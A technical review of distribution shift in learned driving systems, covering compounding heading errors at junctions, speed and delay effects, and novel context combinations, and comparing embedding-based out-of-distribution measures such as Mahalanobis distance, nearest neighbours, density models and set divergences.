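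An early experiment by Ross and colleagues shows why more recordings may not help. A simple controller steered a kart in a video game, using small images of the track. Extra laps by a human expert did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. When the controller drove the training laps itself and the expert supplied the correct steering, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training.

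### Small heading errors at junctions

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) found compounding errors in current end-to-end models. The study collected 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets from driving recordings, HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey. On NAVSIM, which scores plans made at or near positions that a human driver reached, four of the models succeeded in 86% to 95% of turns. In closed loop, the same four passed only 9% to 68%, depending on the model and simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%.

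That comparison involves different turns and different images, so feedback need not explain the whole gap. Developers of five models had trained them or reported results on one of the simulators. Those models passed an average of 64% of turns on that simulator and 36% on the other two simulators. A result for one model, garage, gives a cleaner comparison. Gao and colleagues checked whether the point two seconds ahead on garage's plan stayed within a 1 m corridor around the human path on AlpaSim turns. The point left the corridor in 2% to 3% of frames when garage planned from recorded positions inside junctions, and in 12% when garage was driving.

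On HUGSIM, the researchers started each turn from eight slightly different positions, headings or speeds. For most models, 23% to 41% of turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. It was rarely possible to tell from a car's approach to the junction whether it would fail. Ten metres before the entry, four in five cars had a heading within 2° of the successful ones, and two in five of those cars failed. When failing drives were paired with passing ones, the failing car was further from the human heading in 42% to 63% of pairs at any point before the entry, which is close to half, and in 82% of pairs five metres past it.

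To test whether heading errors cause failures, Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4° at the junction entry in turns that each model otherwise passed. Garage then failed 3 of 17 turns, the researchers' own model failed 5 of 27, and WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44. Garage and the researchers' model failed only when the car was rotated towards the inside of the turn, and WA-JEPA only when it was rotated towards the outside. Moving the car 5 cm sideways caused one failure in 176 runs.

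The reverse experiment started from 71 failed turns and rotated each plan to correct the car's heading error. With this correction, 36 of the turns finished without incident. Rotating the plans by the same angles in random directions rescued only 3. The samples for individual models are small, but the control makes it hard to attribute the rescues to chance. Heading errors cannot explain every failure, since about half of the turns failed even with the correction.

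These results also show that the worst-case bound is too pessimistic for straight roads. On Odyssey, four models passed 33% to 56% of turns but 87% to 91% of equally long straight stretches. Cars drift on straight roads too, but the models usually steer back. How fast errors grow therefore depends on the road as well as the length of the drive.

Some imitation-trained models recover from larger deviations than those in their training data. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a model that left its lane or the road, steered back and resumed its route. Its training drives had started at most 0.25 m and 3° off the normal starting pose and included no demonstrations of recovery. The observation is qualitative, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries succeed.

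A better open-loop score does not guarantee better recovery. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts the open-source model openpilot to closed-loop driving and compares several training recipes. Longer training on recordings produced the lowest open-loop displacement error among the related versions. In closed loop, it also added the most scenes where the model scored zero through its own fault, although the change in overall score was too small to distinguish from noise.

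### Familiar frames at an unfamiliar speed

A model that reads several frames at once can infer speed from the change between them. If the car drives faster than in training, each image may still look familiar, but consecutive images differ more than they did in the training data.

Roosild (2022) tested this with a toy car in a University of Tartu master's thesis, *Driving Speed as a Hidden Factor Behind Distribution Shift*, recording about 20,000 images at each of two speeds on one indoor track. An average lap took 24.3 seconds at the slow speed and 14.8 at the fast one. At 20 images per second on a 17-metre lap, the car moved about 3.5 cm between images when slow and 5.7 cm when fast. A teacher model drove for both datasets because a human steered less smoothly and might have introduced other differences between them.

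Roosild then trained models that predicted the steering angle from one image or three consecutive images. The table gives each model's average steering error on recorded data, in the car's own steering units, and the number of times someone had to reset the car while each model drove.

| Input | Training speed | Error, same speed | Error, other speed | Resets, same speed | Resets, other speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
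| One image | Slow | 0.0232 | 0.0473 | 0 | 10 |
| One image | Fast | 0.0237 | 0.0266 | 2 | 16 |
| Three images | Slow | 0.0888 | 0.1298 | 0 | 20 |
| Three images | Fast | 0.0612 | 0.0614 | 8 | 19 |

In the last row, the open-loop score clearly did not reveal the failure: the error hardly changed at the other speed, but the resets more than doubled. Slow driving needs gentler steering, and the models tended to steer too gently, so the two differences partly cancelled out in the recorded data, but not on the track.

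The thesis gives the resets for two ten-lap trials, but *The Effects of Speed and Delays on Test-Time Performance…* (Tampuu, Roosild and Uduste, 2024), the journal version, gives the same counts per ten laps. The differences between conditions are therefore more reliable than the absolute rates.

The one-image models cannot detect speed, so unfamiliar spacing between images cannot explain their failures. Tampuu and colleagues attribute the failures to a change in the correct answer, which makes this a concept shift. A steering command takes time to have an effect, so a faster car must start turning farther from the bend. Models trained on slow driving turned too late at high speed and hit the outside wall, while those trained on fast driving turned too early at low speed and hit the inside wall.

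Three-image models face an unfamiliar input as well as the same change in the correct answer. To measure how unfamiliar the input was, Roosild recorded the activity of 256 units near the model's output and computed its Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how the training values vary together, to the nearest of three cluster centres. For the model trained on fast driving, the average distance was 16.1 on new data at the same speed and 100.4 on slow data. For the model trained on slow driving, it was 16.6 on new data at the same speed and 65.9 on fast data. The distance separated familiar from unfamiliar speeds almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998.

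Lighting or motion blur might also have differed between the slow and fast recordings, so Roosild made artificial fast data by removing every second image from the slow recordings. This changed the spacing but not the remaining images or the path of the car. The average distance still rose from 17 to 66, with an AUROC of 1.0, but the average steering error rose only about 8%, from 0.071 to 0.077. Real changes of speed had raised the average error of the three-image models by about 26%. The distance therefore detected the unfamiliar spacing very well but greatly overstated its effect on steering error. Much of the extra error at a real new speed probably came from a change in the correct steering.

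The near-perfect separation also depends on the distance measure. When Tampuu and colleagues instead used the average distance to the five nearest training examples, AUROC ranged from 0.718 to 0.932 across models, distance measures and places in the network. All these results come from one toy car on one track.

Delay can cause similar trouble, since a late command takes effect when the car is further along the road. Tampuu and colleagues added artificial delay to a model trained on a separate set of faster laps. The model could drive at its training speed with a delay of 24 or 49 milliseconds, but not with 74 or more. Its score on recorded data would be the same at all these delays, because delay doesn't change the prediction for a given image.

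A larger simulated system strayed from its route more often when its commands were updated less often. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran the same vision-language-action model on 32 short CARLA routes at two control rates. With a new command every 50 milliseconds, the model completed 94.0% of the route on average and deviated from it 4.3 times per kilometre. When it used each command for two steps, it completed 82.1% and deviated 11.3 times per kilometre. The driving scores were nearly the same, at 32.9 and 34.0, because the model covered more of the route at the faster rate but also committed more infractions. The slower rate had only one run, so small differences between the two mean little.

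### Familiar parts in new combinations

A scene can be new even when every part of it is familiar. *Fail2Drive*, for example, includes a scenario in which a pedestrian crosses beside roadworks. A model's training data may include crossing pedestrians and roadworks, but never together.

In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) measured how such combinations affect a trajectory predictor. They took about 500,000 road-user trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and assigned each road user an ego context and a social context. The ego context describes the road user's own motion, lane, speed relative to the limit, and nearby signs and crossings. The social context describes other road users, including how fast they are approaching and whether they are likely to reach the same point at about the same time. Both contexts use only the observed history, not the future that the model must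 predict.

An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, reduced each description to 16 numbers. Clustering then produced 11 ego contexts and 11 social contexts for each type of road user, or 121 possible pairs. Stoler and colleagues built two tests by keeping some pairs out of training:

- In the closed-world test, both contexts occur in the training data but never together.
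- In the open-world test, at least one of the two contexts never occurs in the training data.

They trained a separate copy of Motion Transformer, an established predictor, for each test. The table gives each copy's errors on familiar and unfamiliar pairs. The last error column includes the (1 − p)² penalty for giving the best path a low probability.

| Test | minADE | minFDE | minFDE with probability penalty | Average increase |
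|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | 2.11 → 2.11 (+0.2%) | 4.63 → 4.99 (+7.8%) | 5.12 → 5.47 (+6.9%) | 5.0% |
| Open-world | 1.97 → 2.12 (+7.8%) | 4.33 → 5.15 (+19.0%) | 4.82 → 5.65 (+17.4%) | 14.7% |

New pairings of familiar contexts hardly changed the average error over the forecast (minADE), but they clearly increased the error at the final position. Someone reporting only minADE would have missed the closed-world gap.

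Part of the increase may reflect difficulty rather than novelty. Stoler and colleagues held out contexts in which simple extrapolation of past motion worked badly, and the resulting test sets were about 20% harder by that measure. They averaged results over difficulty classes to reduce this effect, but may not have removed it entirely. Because the two tests were similarly hard, the contrast between 5.0% and 14.7% is better evidence than either figure alone, and it suggests that a missing context does more harm than a missing combination. They tested only one type of predictor and did not report the spread across training runs.

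They also added two components to the predictor, one that combines small network modules according to the two contexts and one that makes the model estimate how hard each forecast is. Together they reduced the reported gaps to 2.8% and 11.5%. However, both figures compare the improved model on unfamiliar pairs with the original model on familiar ones. Measured against the improved model's scores on familiar pairs, the average gap is about 7% in the closed-world test and 13% in the open-world test. The additions reduced errors on unfamiliar pairs, but the closed-world gap widened by this measure because performance on familiar pairs improved more.

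Collecting data for every combination of contexts quickly becomes impractical. A third set of 11 contexts, perhaps for weather and lighting, would raise the number of combinations from 121 to 1,331. A distance measure must also consider the contexts jointly. In the closed-world test, each ego and social context occurs in the training data, so a measure that checked them separately would miss the new combination.

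### Measuring sequences along the model's own route

To detect unfamiliar timing, an embedding has to represent a sequence as well as its individual frames. Averaging the frame embeddings is not enough, because shuffling the frames doesn't change the average. Roosild's frame-skipping experiment can be used as a check. If removing every second frame from a familiar recording barely changes its distance from the training data, the embedding captures little about speed. The log should also include the time between frames and the delay before each command, since the images may not show either.

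The measurement should also use scenes from the route that the model drives. If a separate encoder computes distance on recorded scenes, the result is the same for every model with the same training data, so it cannot distinguish a model that turns safely from one that leaves the road. A closed-loop run supplies the scenes that the model itself reaches, which can be compared with new expert drives over the same roads. The encoder must also be sensitive enough to detect small changes in the image. At the junctions in *LaWanle*, a rotation of 4° mattered far more than a shift of 5 cm, although both change the image only slightly.

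Starting the car off its normal path can show how well a model recovers. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* proposes sideways offsets of up to 3 m and heading offsets of up to 30°. A run counts as a recovery if, within five seconds and without a collision, the car comes within 0.5 m of the lane's centre and 5° of its direction and stays there for one second. Plotting the recovery rate against the size of the offset would show at what offsets the model stops recovering reliably.

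However, artificial offsets cannot replace the model's own errors as training data. Gao and colleagues trained a model on examples of returning to the correct path, and it then recovered from 23 of 27 artificial deviations. A control model trained for just as long without new data recovered from 14. But the extra examples did not improve the turns the model drove by itself on any of the three simulators.

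Closed-loop tests can introduce distribution shifts of their own. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a study of the Bench2Drive protocol, points out that the test program sets the spacing of the points that guide a car along its route. Changing the spacing changes the distribution of distances to the next point, so a model that takes those points as input can receive unfamiliar inputs even on a familiar road.

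## Choosing an embedding and computing distance

An embedding can only reflect what its encoder receives and responds to. For example, a distance computed from camera images cannot reflect a change in the spacing of route points, because that change does not alter the view of the road. The distance formula then determines how much each difference counts. A poor choice of input, encoder or formula can give a dangerous scene a small distance from the training data.

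### What to encode

The model's own query is the natural embedding to start with. PlanT 2.0 uses no camera images, so an image-based distance would raise false alarms in fog. Similarly, when a trajectory predictor receives only tracks and a map, an image encoder may respond to hay bales that are not in the predictor's input. That response is useful to a safety monitor, but it is not evidence that the predictor's input is unfamiliar.

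| Encoded input | Shifts it can register | Shifts it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One camera image | Weather, light, large new objects | Speed, timing, most traffic rules |
| Map | Lane layout, junction shape, direction of traffic | Traffic, temporary obstacles, weather |
| Road users' motion | Speeds, density, interactions | Obstacles without a track, appearance |
| Sequence of frames and actions | Timing, unusual manoeuvres | Anything the sensors do not record |

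Using consecutive frames and the driver's actions, rather than single images, can make a shift easier to detect. In *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues (2022) trained an encoder on 4,571 street images without pedestrians, then tested whether images with pedestrians received higher novelty scores than images without. With single images, the AUROC was 0.726, meaning that a random test image with a pedestrian scored higher than a random one without 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With three consecutive frames and the driver's actions, the AUROC rose to 0.792.

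Ranjbar and colleagues point out that drivers behave differently near pedestrians, so some of the gain may come from the driver slowing down rather than from the pedestrian. A monitor could lose that part of the gain when a learned model is driving, because if the model fails to slow down for a pedestrian, its action looks like ordinary driving.

Another problem is that the number of road users varies between traffic scenes. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (Westny, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026) treats a scene as a graph whose nodes are road users, each with a position, velocity and orientation at every time step. Where a map exists, its lanes are added. The encoder gives each road user a vector of 32 numbers, and the scene's embedding is the average of these vectors.

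Averaging road users' vectors gives every scene an embedding of the same size, but it dilutes rare behaviour. If one of 30 road users drives against the traffic, the scene's embedding changes by only a thirtieth as much as that road user's vector. For finding single dangerous road users, it is therefore better to compute a distance for each one and keep the largest.

### Which encoder

Hand-chosen features, such as speed, number of lanes or time to collision, show a developer why a scene is far from the training data. But they miss whatever the developer left out, and they tend to describe superficial properties of the traffic. Westny and colleagues argue that comparing speeds, densities and map structures does not by itself capture how road users interact.

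Using a hidden layer of the driving model requires no such list. The layer reflects how the model represents the scene, which is why Roosild's toy-car models could separate familiar from unfamiliar speeds so well. Chen and Wang's master's thesis, *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (2025), took the same approach with an object detector in CARLA. Overall, the detector did worse on images whose hidden-layer features were further from those of its training images. However, the test images included pictures with heavy artificial noise and unrelated photographs of animals, which are easier to recognize as unfamiliar than most new traffic scenes.

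A hidden layer may share the model's shortcuts. PlanT 2.0, for instance, depended on cones to recognize roadworks. If its hidden layer hardly responds to the warning sign, roadworks without cones will lie close to thousands of open roads in the training data, and the distance will be small even though the model fails there. A hidden layer also changes whenever the model is retrained, so distances from two versions are not comparable. Suppliers may also not give access to it.

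A scene autoencoder's embedding tends to favour whatever contributes most to the reconstruction error, which in an image means large areas such as road, sky and buildings. Westny and colleagues counter this with a second task. From the embedding Z, their network must rebuild the observed motion X and also predict the future motion Y, so it minimizes

‖Rec(Z) − X‖² + ‖Pred(Z) − Y‖²

where Rec and Pred are two decoders that they discard after training. The second term rewards the network for keeping details that affect what happens next, even if they contribute little to the reconstruction.

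This encoder was trained on all 24 datasets being compared. The largest has 144 times as many scenes as the smallest, so the sampling was adjusted to draw only about 12 times as many training examples from it. Joint training suits a comparison of existing datasets because it represents each one fairly. A monitor for future driving can't be trained this way because the future scenes aren't available yet. An encoder trained only on familiar scenes may give a new kind of scene an embedding close to those of ordinary scenes.

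A vision foundation model is a large image encoder trained on a broad collection of images. A developer can use it frozen, with its weights unchanged, to monitor a driving system without access to that system's internals. The encoder's training images may include many hay bales. This is not a drawback, because the distance compares the query with the driving data, and an encoder that represents bales well is more likely to place them apart from an open road.

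However, a frozen encoder's features don't reflect the driving model's weaknesses. In its usual form, the encoder also processes one image at a time, so it cannot detect unfamiliar timing. It may also represent a familiar street with traffic on the wrong side as an ordinary street.

A developer can easily check any of these encoders with edited pairs of scenes. For instance, they can encode the same roadworks with and without cones, then compare the change in the embedding with the variation among ordinary scenes. If ordinary scenes vary just as much in the same direction, no distance formula can reliably detect the missing cones from the embedding.

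### Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance counts a difference of one unit equally in every direction of the embedding. Mahalanobis distance measures each difference relative to how much the training scenes vary in that direction. For a query with embedding z, and training embeddings with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ,

d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates with mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(4, 0.25), so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The query (3, 0) is 3 units from the mean, which is 3/2 = 1.5 standard deviations. The query (0, 2) is 2 units from the mean, but that is 2/0.5 = 4 standard deviations. These are the Mahalanobis distances, and they rank the second query as much more unusual. Many papers leave out the square root in the formula, which keeps the ranking but changes the values to 2.25 and 16.

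Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues were early to apply this distance to driving, in *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning* (2020). They trained a small image network to treat every training image as its own class, which places visually similar images close together without labels. The network turned each image into 256 numbers. They then fitted one Gaussian to these numbers for 11,000 images of American streets in clear daylight and used the squared distance from it as the novelty score.

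Night images were furthest from the training data. Images from KITTI, a dataset recorded in the German city of Karlsruhe, were closer than American daytime images with clouds, rain, fog or snow. This is reasonable because KITTI consists mainly of clear daytime scenes, but it shows that this embedding responds more to weather and light than to country. A developer would learn little from these distances about whether a model was ready for German roads.

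The same paper compared distance with the errors of SegNet, a network that assigns a class to every pixel. Across 100 clear daytime images and 115 night images, distance and error were both higher at night. This supports the method, but any score that separated day from night would have shown much the same pattern.

In an ideal Gaussian with D dimensions, the squared distance from the mean averages D. An ordinary scene in a 256-dimensional embedding therefore lies about √256 = 16 from the mean. Roosild, also using 256 units, found averages of just over 16 for familiar speeds. The same distance would be extreme in two dimensions, so raw values from different embeddings are not comparable. Stating where a query falls among the distances of familiar scenes makes them comparable.

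Those familiar scenes should be kept out of the data used to fit the Gaussian, because comparing new scenes with the fitted ones would make every new scene look shifted. A covariance matrix for 256 dimensions has 32,896 distinct entries, and the SegNet experiment had only 729 training images to estimate them. If that many images came from an ideal Gaussian, the images used for fitting would lie at a root-mean-square distance of 16, while new images from the same distribution would lie at about 19.9.

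If there are no more training scenes than dimensions, the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse. Even with plenty of scenes, Σ may be nearly singular, with almost no variance in some directions. Dividing by a tiny variance turns noise into a huge distance. For example, if the training variance in one direction is 10⁻⁶ and a query deviates from the mean by 0.01 in that direction, that deviation alone adds 10⁻⁴/10⁻⁶ = 100 to the squared distance.

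The simplest fix is to replace Σ with Σ + εI, which adds a small constant ε to the variance in every direction. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses ε = 10⁻⁵ on embeddings scaled to length 1. In the example, that value cuts the contribution from 100 to about 9. But the effect of a fixed ε depends on the scale of the embedding, and a very large ε makes the distance behave like Euclidean distance.

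Westny and colleagues tie the constant to the data. They keep the 16 directions of their 32-dimensional embedding with the most variance, set the variance in the rest to zero and then add

ε = 0.003 · tr(Σ)/32

to all of them. Since tr(Σ)/32 is the average variance per dimension, ε is 0.3% of that average. The 16 weak directions still count, because a deviation there is divided by ε. Simply deleting them would make the distance blind to any scene that differs from the training data only in ways the training data never varied.

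For classifiers, the Mahalanobis distance is usually computed with one mean for each class and a shared covariance, taking the smallest distance to any class mean. Driving scenes rarely come with suitable classes, so Ranjbar and colleagues used a single mean. Both versions assume that embeddings form roughly elliptical, Gaussian clouds. Müller and Hein (2025) tested this assumption on image classifiers in *Mahalanobis++* and found it badly wrong for many of them. The lengths of the embedding vectors varied far more than they would under a Gaussian distribution, both within and between classes.

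Vector length then distorted the scores, because images with short vectors were scored as familiar whatever they contained. Black and single-colour images often produce short vectors. One classifier, SwinV2, failed to flag enough images in 10 of 17 tests with such simple synthetic pictures. A blocked camera might well cause the same problem in a car.

Dividing every embedding by its length before fitting the Gaussian largely fixed this. SwinV2 then passed all 17 tests. Across 44 classifiers, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. FPR95 is the share of shifted images accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images. Results got slightly worse for a few networks whose embedding lengths were not a problem to begin with, so the lengths are worth plotting first. These results come from photographs of objects and may not fully transfer to street scenes.

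### Nearest neighbours and density

A single Gaussian can also give a small distance to a query that is far from the training data. Suppose a one-dimensional embedding places half the training scenes, all motorways, near −5 and the other half, all city streets, near +5, each group with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0, so a query at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, even though almost no training scenes are near it.

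Distance to the k-th nearest training scene avoids the assumption of one cloud. In the version by Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, every embedding is scaled to length 1, and the score is

r<sub>k</sub>(z) = ‖z − z<sub>(k)</sub>‖

where z<sub>(k)</sub> is the k-th closest training embedding. With k = 1, one mislabelled or freakish training scene is enough to make a similar query look familiar. A very large k makes every scene in a small but legitimate cluster look strange. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and settled on 50 for one image dataset and 200 for another.

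Driving logs complicate the choice because consecutive frames are nearly identical. At ten frames per second, the 50 nearest neighbours of a query could all come from the same five seconds of one drive. Keeping only the closest frame from each drive gives a better idea of how many separate times the training data covered such a scene. Adding more scenes of the same kind also brings the neighbours closer, so two models' distances are comparable only after adjusting for the number of training scenes.

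In high dimensions, the nearest and farthest points can also be almost equally far away. For independent random vectors of length 1 with 768 coordinates, nearly every pair is about 1.41 apart, with a standard deviation of under 0.03. Nearest-neighbour distance still works on real embeddings because they vary mostly along far fewer directions.

Neither distance is clearly better in general. With the same classifier, Sun and colleagues found an average FPR95 of 29.2% for nearest neighbours and 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance, although Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five test datasets and far worse on the other two. In the later comparison by Müller and Hein, Mahalanobis distance on scaled embeddings averaged 34.9% across the 44 classifiers and nearest neighbours averaged 48.9%. The ranking depends on the encoder and on whether the embeddings are scaled, so both distances are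 worth trying on your own data.

Density estimation takes a third route. It fits a probability density p to the training embeddings and scores a query by −log p(z). With a single Gaussian this gives the same ranking as Mahalanobis distance. A Gaussian mixture adds several together,

p(z) = Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub> N(z; μ<sub>j</sub>, Σ<sub>j</sub>)

with weights w<sub>j</sub> that sum to 1. With one Gaussian for the motorways and another for the city streets, the density at 0 is about 130,000 times lower than at the centre of either group. Each Gaussian has its own covariance matrix, however, and must estimate it from only part of the data, so regularization matters even more.

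A normalizing flow drops the assumption of elliptical clouds. It learns a reversible function g that turns the training embeddings into approximately standard normal noise, and then

p(z) = N(g(z); 0, I) · |det J<sub>g</sub>(z)|

The determinant of the Jacobian J<sub>g</sub> corrects for how much g stretches space around z. In a common design, each layer leaves half the coordinates unchanged and uses them to compute how far to scale and shift the other half. This makes the layer easy to reverse and its determinant easy to calculate. This approach requires training another network, which can overfit a small dataset.

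Ranjbar and colleagues (2022) used a simpler density on the unit sphere, the von Mises–Fisher distribution. Its formula is C exp(κ μᵀz), where μ is the average direction, κ controls the concentration and C is a constant. It ranks scenes only by their angle to μ. On street images, its AUROC was 0.757 for detecting rain, 0.690 for dusk or dawn and 0.804 for night. Some of the errors came from the dataset's labels, since several bright, dry scenes were labeled as rainy.

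A query can have a high density and still be unlike any training scene. The density of a standard normal distribution in 768 dimensions peaks at zero, but nearly all samples lie about 28 units away from it. A query close to zero would score as extremely familiar even though no training scene is there. An unusually small distance from the mean or an unusually high density can therefore also indicate an unfamiliar scene.

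### A benchmark on street images

Keser and colleagues tested four families of vision foundation models as encoders for driving images. CLIP learned from images paired with text, DINO and DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and Grounding DINO learned to find objects that a text describes. For each encoder, they compared five ways of scoring an image: average similarity to the training images, similarity to their mean, a one-class support vector machine (which learns a boundary around the training data), a Gaussian mixture and a normalizing flow.

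The Cityscapes training images defined what was familiar, and its validation images served as new familiar examples. The shifted images came from 12 synthetic and real datasets. One, Lost and Found, contains real obstacles on the road, and another has objects that a generative model painted into Cityscapes images. Others have synthetic fog, rain or lens flare, or real fog, night, rain and snow. The baselines were seven established detection methods, all run on a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. The table gives the AUROC for a selection.

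| Method | Real obstacles | Painted-in objects | Synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN (output confidence) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Nearest neighbours in the segmentation network | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm (size of gradients) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Swin-B trained on ImageNet, flow | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Grounding DINO with Swin-B, flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

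The last two rows have the same architecture and the same kind of density model, so the gap between them comes from the encoder's training. The poor result for nearest neighbours may be due to the encoder rather than the distance, because that baseline used the segmentation network's features and the benchmark did not test nearest neighbours on a foundation model's embeddings.

The choice of score mattered a lot for some encoders, and a more flexible density was not always better. On the painted-in objects, Grounding DINO with Swin-B had an AUROC of 0.60 with average similarity, 0.76 with a Gaussian mixture and 0.99 with a flow. The largest convolutional CLIP network scored 0.93 to 0.94 with all three. For the largest DINOv2 model on real obstacles, average similarity was the best of the three at 0.90, and the flow reached only 0.83.

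Averaging a query image's cosine similarity to every training image gives the same result as comparing the query with one average direction. An image identical to a rare training image can therefore score as unfamiliar, which cannot happen when the score uses only the nearest training image.

The near-perfect scores also need some caution, because synthetic fog and painted-in objects may leave editing traces that an encoder could respond to. At the usual 95% setting, Grounding DINO with Swin-B and a flow let through at most 2% of shifted images on synthetic rain but 35% on real rain. Light synthetic fog was about as hard, at 36%. The published tables also show the two best versions of each encoder, picked by their test results, so a developer who picks an encoder without access to the shifted images should expect somewhat lower scores.

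Keser and colleagues then checked whether perception networks make more errors on images that score as unfamiliar. They tested segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on street images from India, using mean IoU, the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. They kept only the images most similar to Cityscapes, as judged by Grounding DINO and a flow.

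| Images kept | Mean IoU, ResNet-50 (%) | Mean IoU, ResNet-101 (%) | Mean IoU, MobileNetV3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Most similar 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| Most similar 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Most similar 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

As the monitor rejects less familiar images, accuracy on the rest rises steadily for three networks that the monitor had no access to, so the distance carries some information about errors. The gain is modest, however. Rejecting three quarters of all images adds only 4 to 6 points, and a car could hardly stop for that many scenes. The test also measures only pixel labelling, and a wrongly labelled patch of pavement may not affect how the car drives.

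### Comparing two sets of scenes

Sometimes the question concerns a whole dataset, such as recordings from a new city, and not one query. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly one distribution Q accounts for scenes drawn from another distribution P. It is the average of ln[p(x)/q(x)] over scenes x from P. If both are Gaussian in D dimensions,

KL(P‖Q) = ½ [tr(Σ<sub>Q</sub>⁻¹Σ<sub>P</sub>) + (μ<sub>Q</sub> − μ<sub>P</sub>)ᵀ Σ<sub>Q</sub>⁻¹ (μ<sub>Q</sub> − μ<sub>P</sub>) − D + ln(det Σ<sub>Q</sub> / det Σ<sub>P</sub>)]

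The direction matters. Take a broad distribution N(0, 4) and a narrow one N(0, 1), where the second number is the variance:

KL(narrow‖broad) = ½ (1/4 − 1 + ln 4) ≈ 0.32

KL(broad‖narrow) = ½ (4 − 1 − ln 4) ≈ 0.81

KL(test‖training) is 0.32 when the training data are broad and the test data are narrow. It rises to 0.81 in the reverse case, because many of the test scenes lie where the training set has few. This makes it more useful than KL(training‖test) for finding gaps in coverage. But a positive divergence alone does not prove that anything is missing, since the value is 0.32 even when the broad training data cover the narrow test data well.

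Westny and colleagues use this formula to study transfer between 24 datasets. Each dataset's covariance is the variation between the average embeddings of its scenes plus the average variation among road users within a scene. Without the second term, the formula would not distinguish a street where everyone moves alike from one with a bus, a cyclist and a pedestrian whose embeddings happen to have the same average.

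KL divergence inverts a covariance matrix, so, like Mahalanobis distance, it is overly sensitive to directions with very small variance. If the training variance in one direction is 10⁻⁶ and the test variance is 10⁻³, that direction alone adds about 496 to the divergence. Adding 10⁻⁴ to both variances reduces this contribution to about 3.8. Papers that report a KL value should therefore also report the regularization.

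Wasserstein distance is the least average effort needed to move one distribution onto the other. Its second-order version minimizes the average squared distance between paired points, over all ways of pairing them. For two Gaussians,

W₂² = ‖μ<sub>P</sub> − μ<sub>Q</sub>‖² + tr[Σ<sub>P</sub> + Σ<sub>Q</sub> − 2(Σ<sub>Q</sub><sup>1/2</sup> Σ<sub>P</sub> Σ<sub>Q</sub><sup>1/2</sup>)<sup>1/2</sup>]

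For the broad and narrow distributions, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, this is (2 − 1)² = 1, so W₂ = 1 in both directions. The formula requires no matrix inversion, so it works even when a covariance matrix is singular. But W₂ is in the embedding's units, so doubling one coordinate changes the result.

One can estimate the distance without the Gaussian assumption by pairing the actual scenes of the two sets, but this estimate converges very slowly in high dimensions. In the worst case, the error shrinks like n<sup>−1/D</sup>, where n is the number of scenes and D is the dimension of the embedding, so halving the error in 32 dimensions would take about four billion times as many scenes. Practitioners usually either reduce the embedding to a few dimensions or accept the Gaussian formula, which measures only differences in means and covariances.

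Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarities within each set with similarities between the sets:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent scenes from one set, y and y′ are independent scenes from the other, and k is a similarity function, often k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²). With this k, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Computing MMD doesn't require fitting a Gaussian to the data or inverting a covariance matrix.

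The result depends heavily on the width σ. For the broad and narrow distributions, MMD² is about 0.094 with σ = 1 but only 0.0006 with σ = 10, because at that width almost every pair of points counts as similar. With a very small σ, hardly any pair does. The problem is worse in high dimensions, where distances between pairs are so alike that a slightly wrong σ makes either all pairs count as similar or none. A common choice for σ is the median distance between pairs of scenes. To judge whether an MMD value exceeds chance, one can pool the two sets, repeatedly split the pool at random and recompute MMD for each split. The splits must keep each drive whole, or the similarity between neighbouring frames will make chance differences look significant.

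All of these set distances are poor at revealing a few extreme scenes. Suppose 99% of test scenes match a training distribution N(0, 1) and 1% lie near 10. A Gaussian fitted to the test set has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1.99, which gives KL(test‖training) ≈ 0.16. That is half the value for the harmless case where test data is narrow and training data is broad. Measuring each test scene's distance separately would reveal the outliers.

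### Why distances on a t-SNE plot mislead

Papers on embeddings often include a t-SNE plot, which arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. t-SNE does not try to preserve large distances, so the gap between two clusters on the plot is not a reliable measure of the distance between two datasets. The clusters themselves can also be misleading.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which a t-SNE plot shows two clear clusters although all the original points are almost equally far apart. It also proves that tiny changes to the input distances can produce a completely different plot. Conversely, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found real datasets with well-separated groups that t-SNE failed to separate, even with different settings or better optimization.

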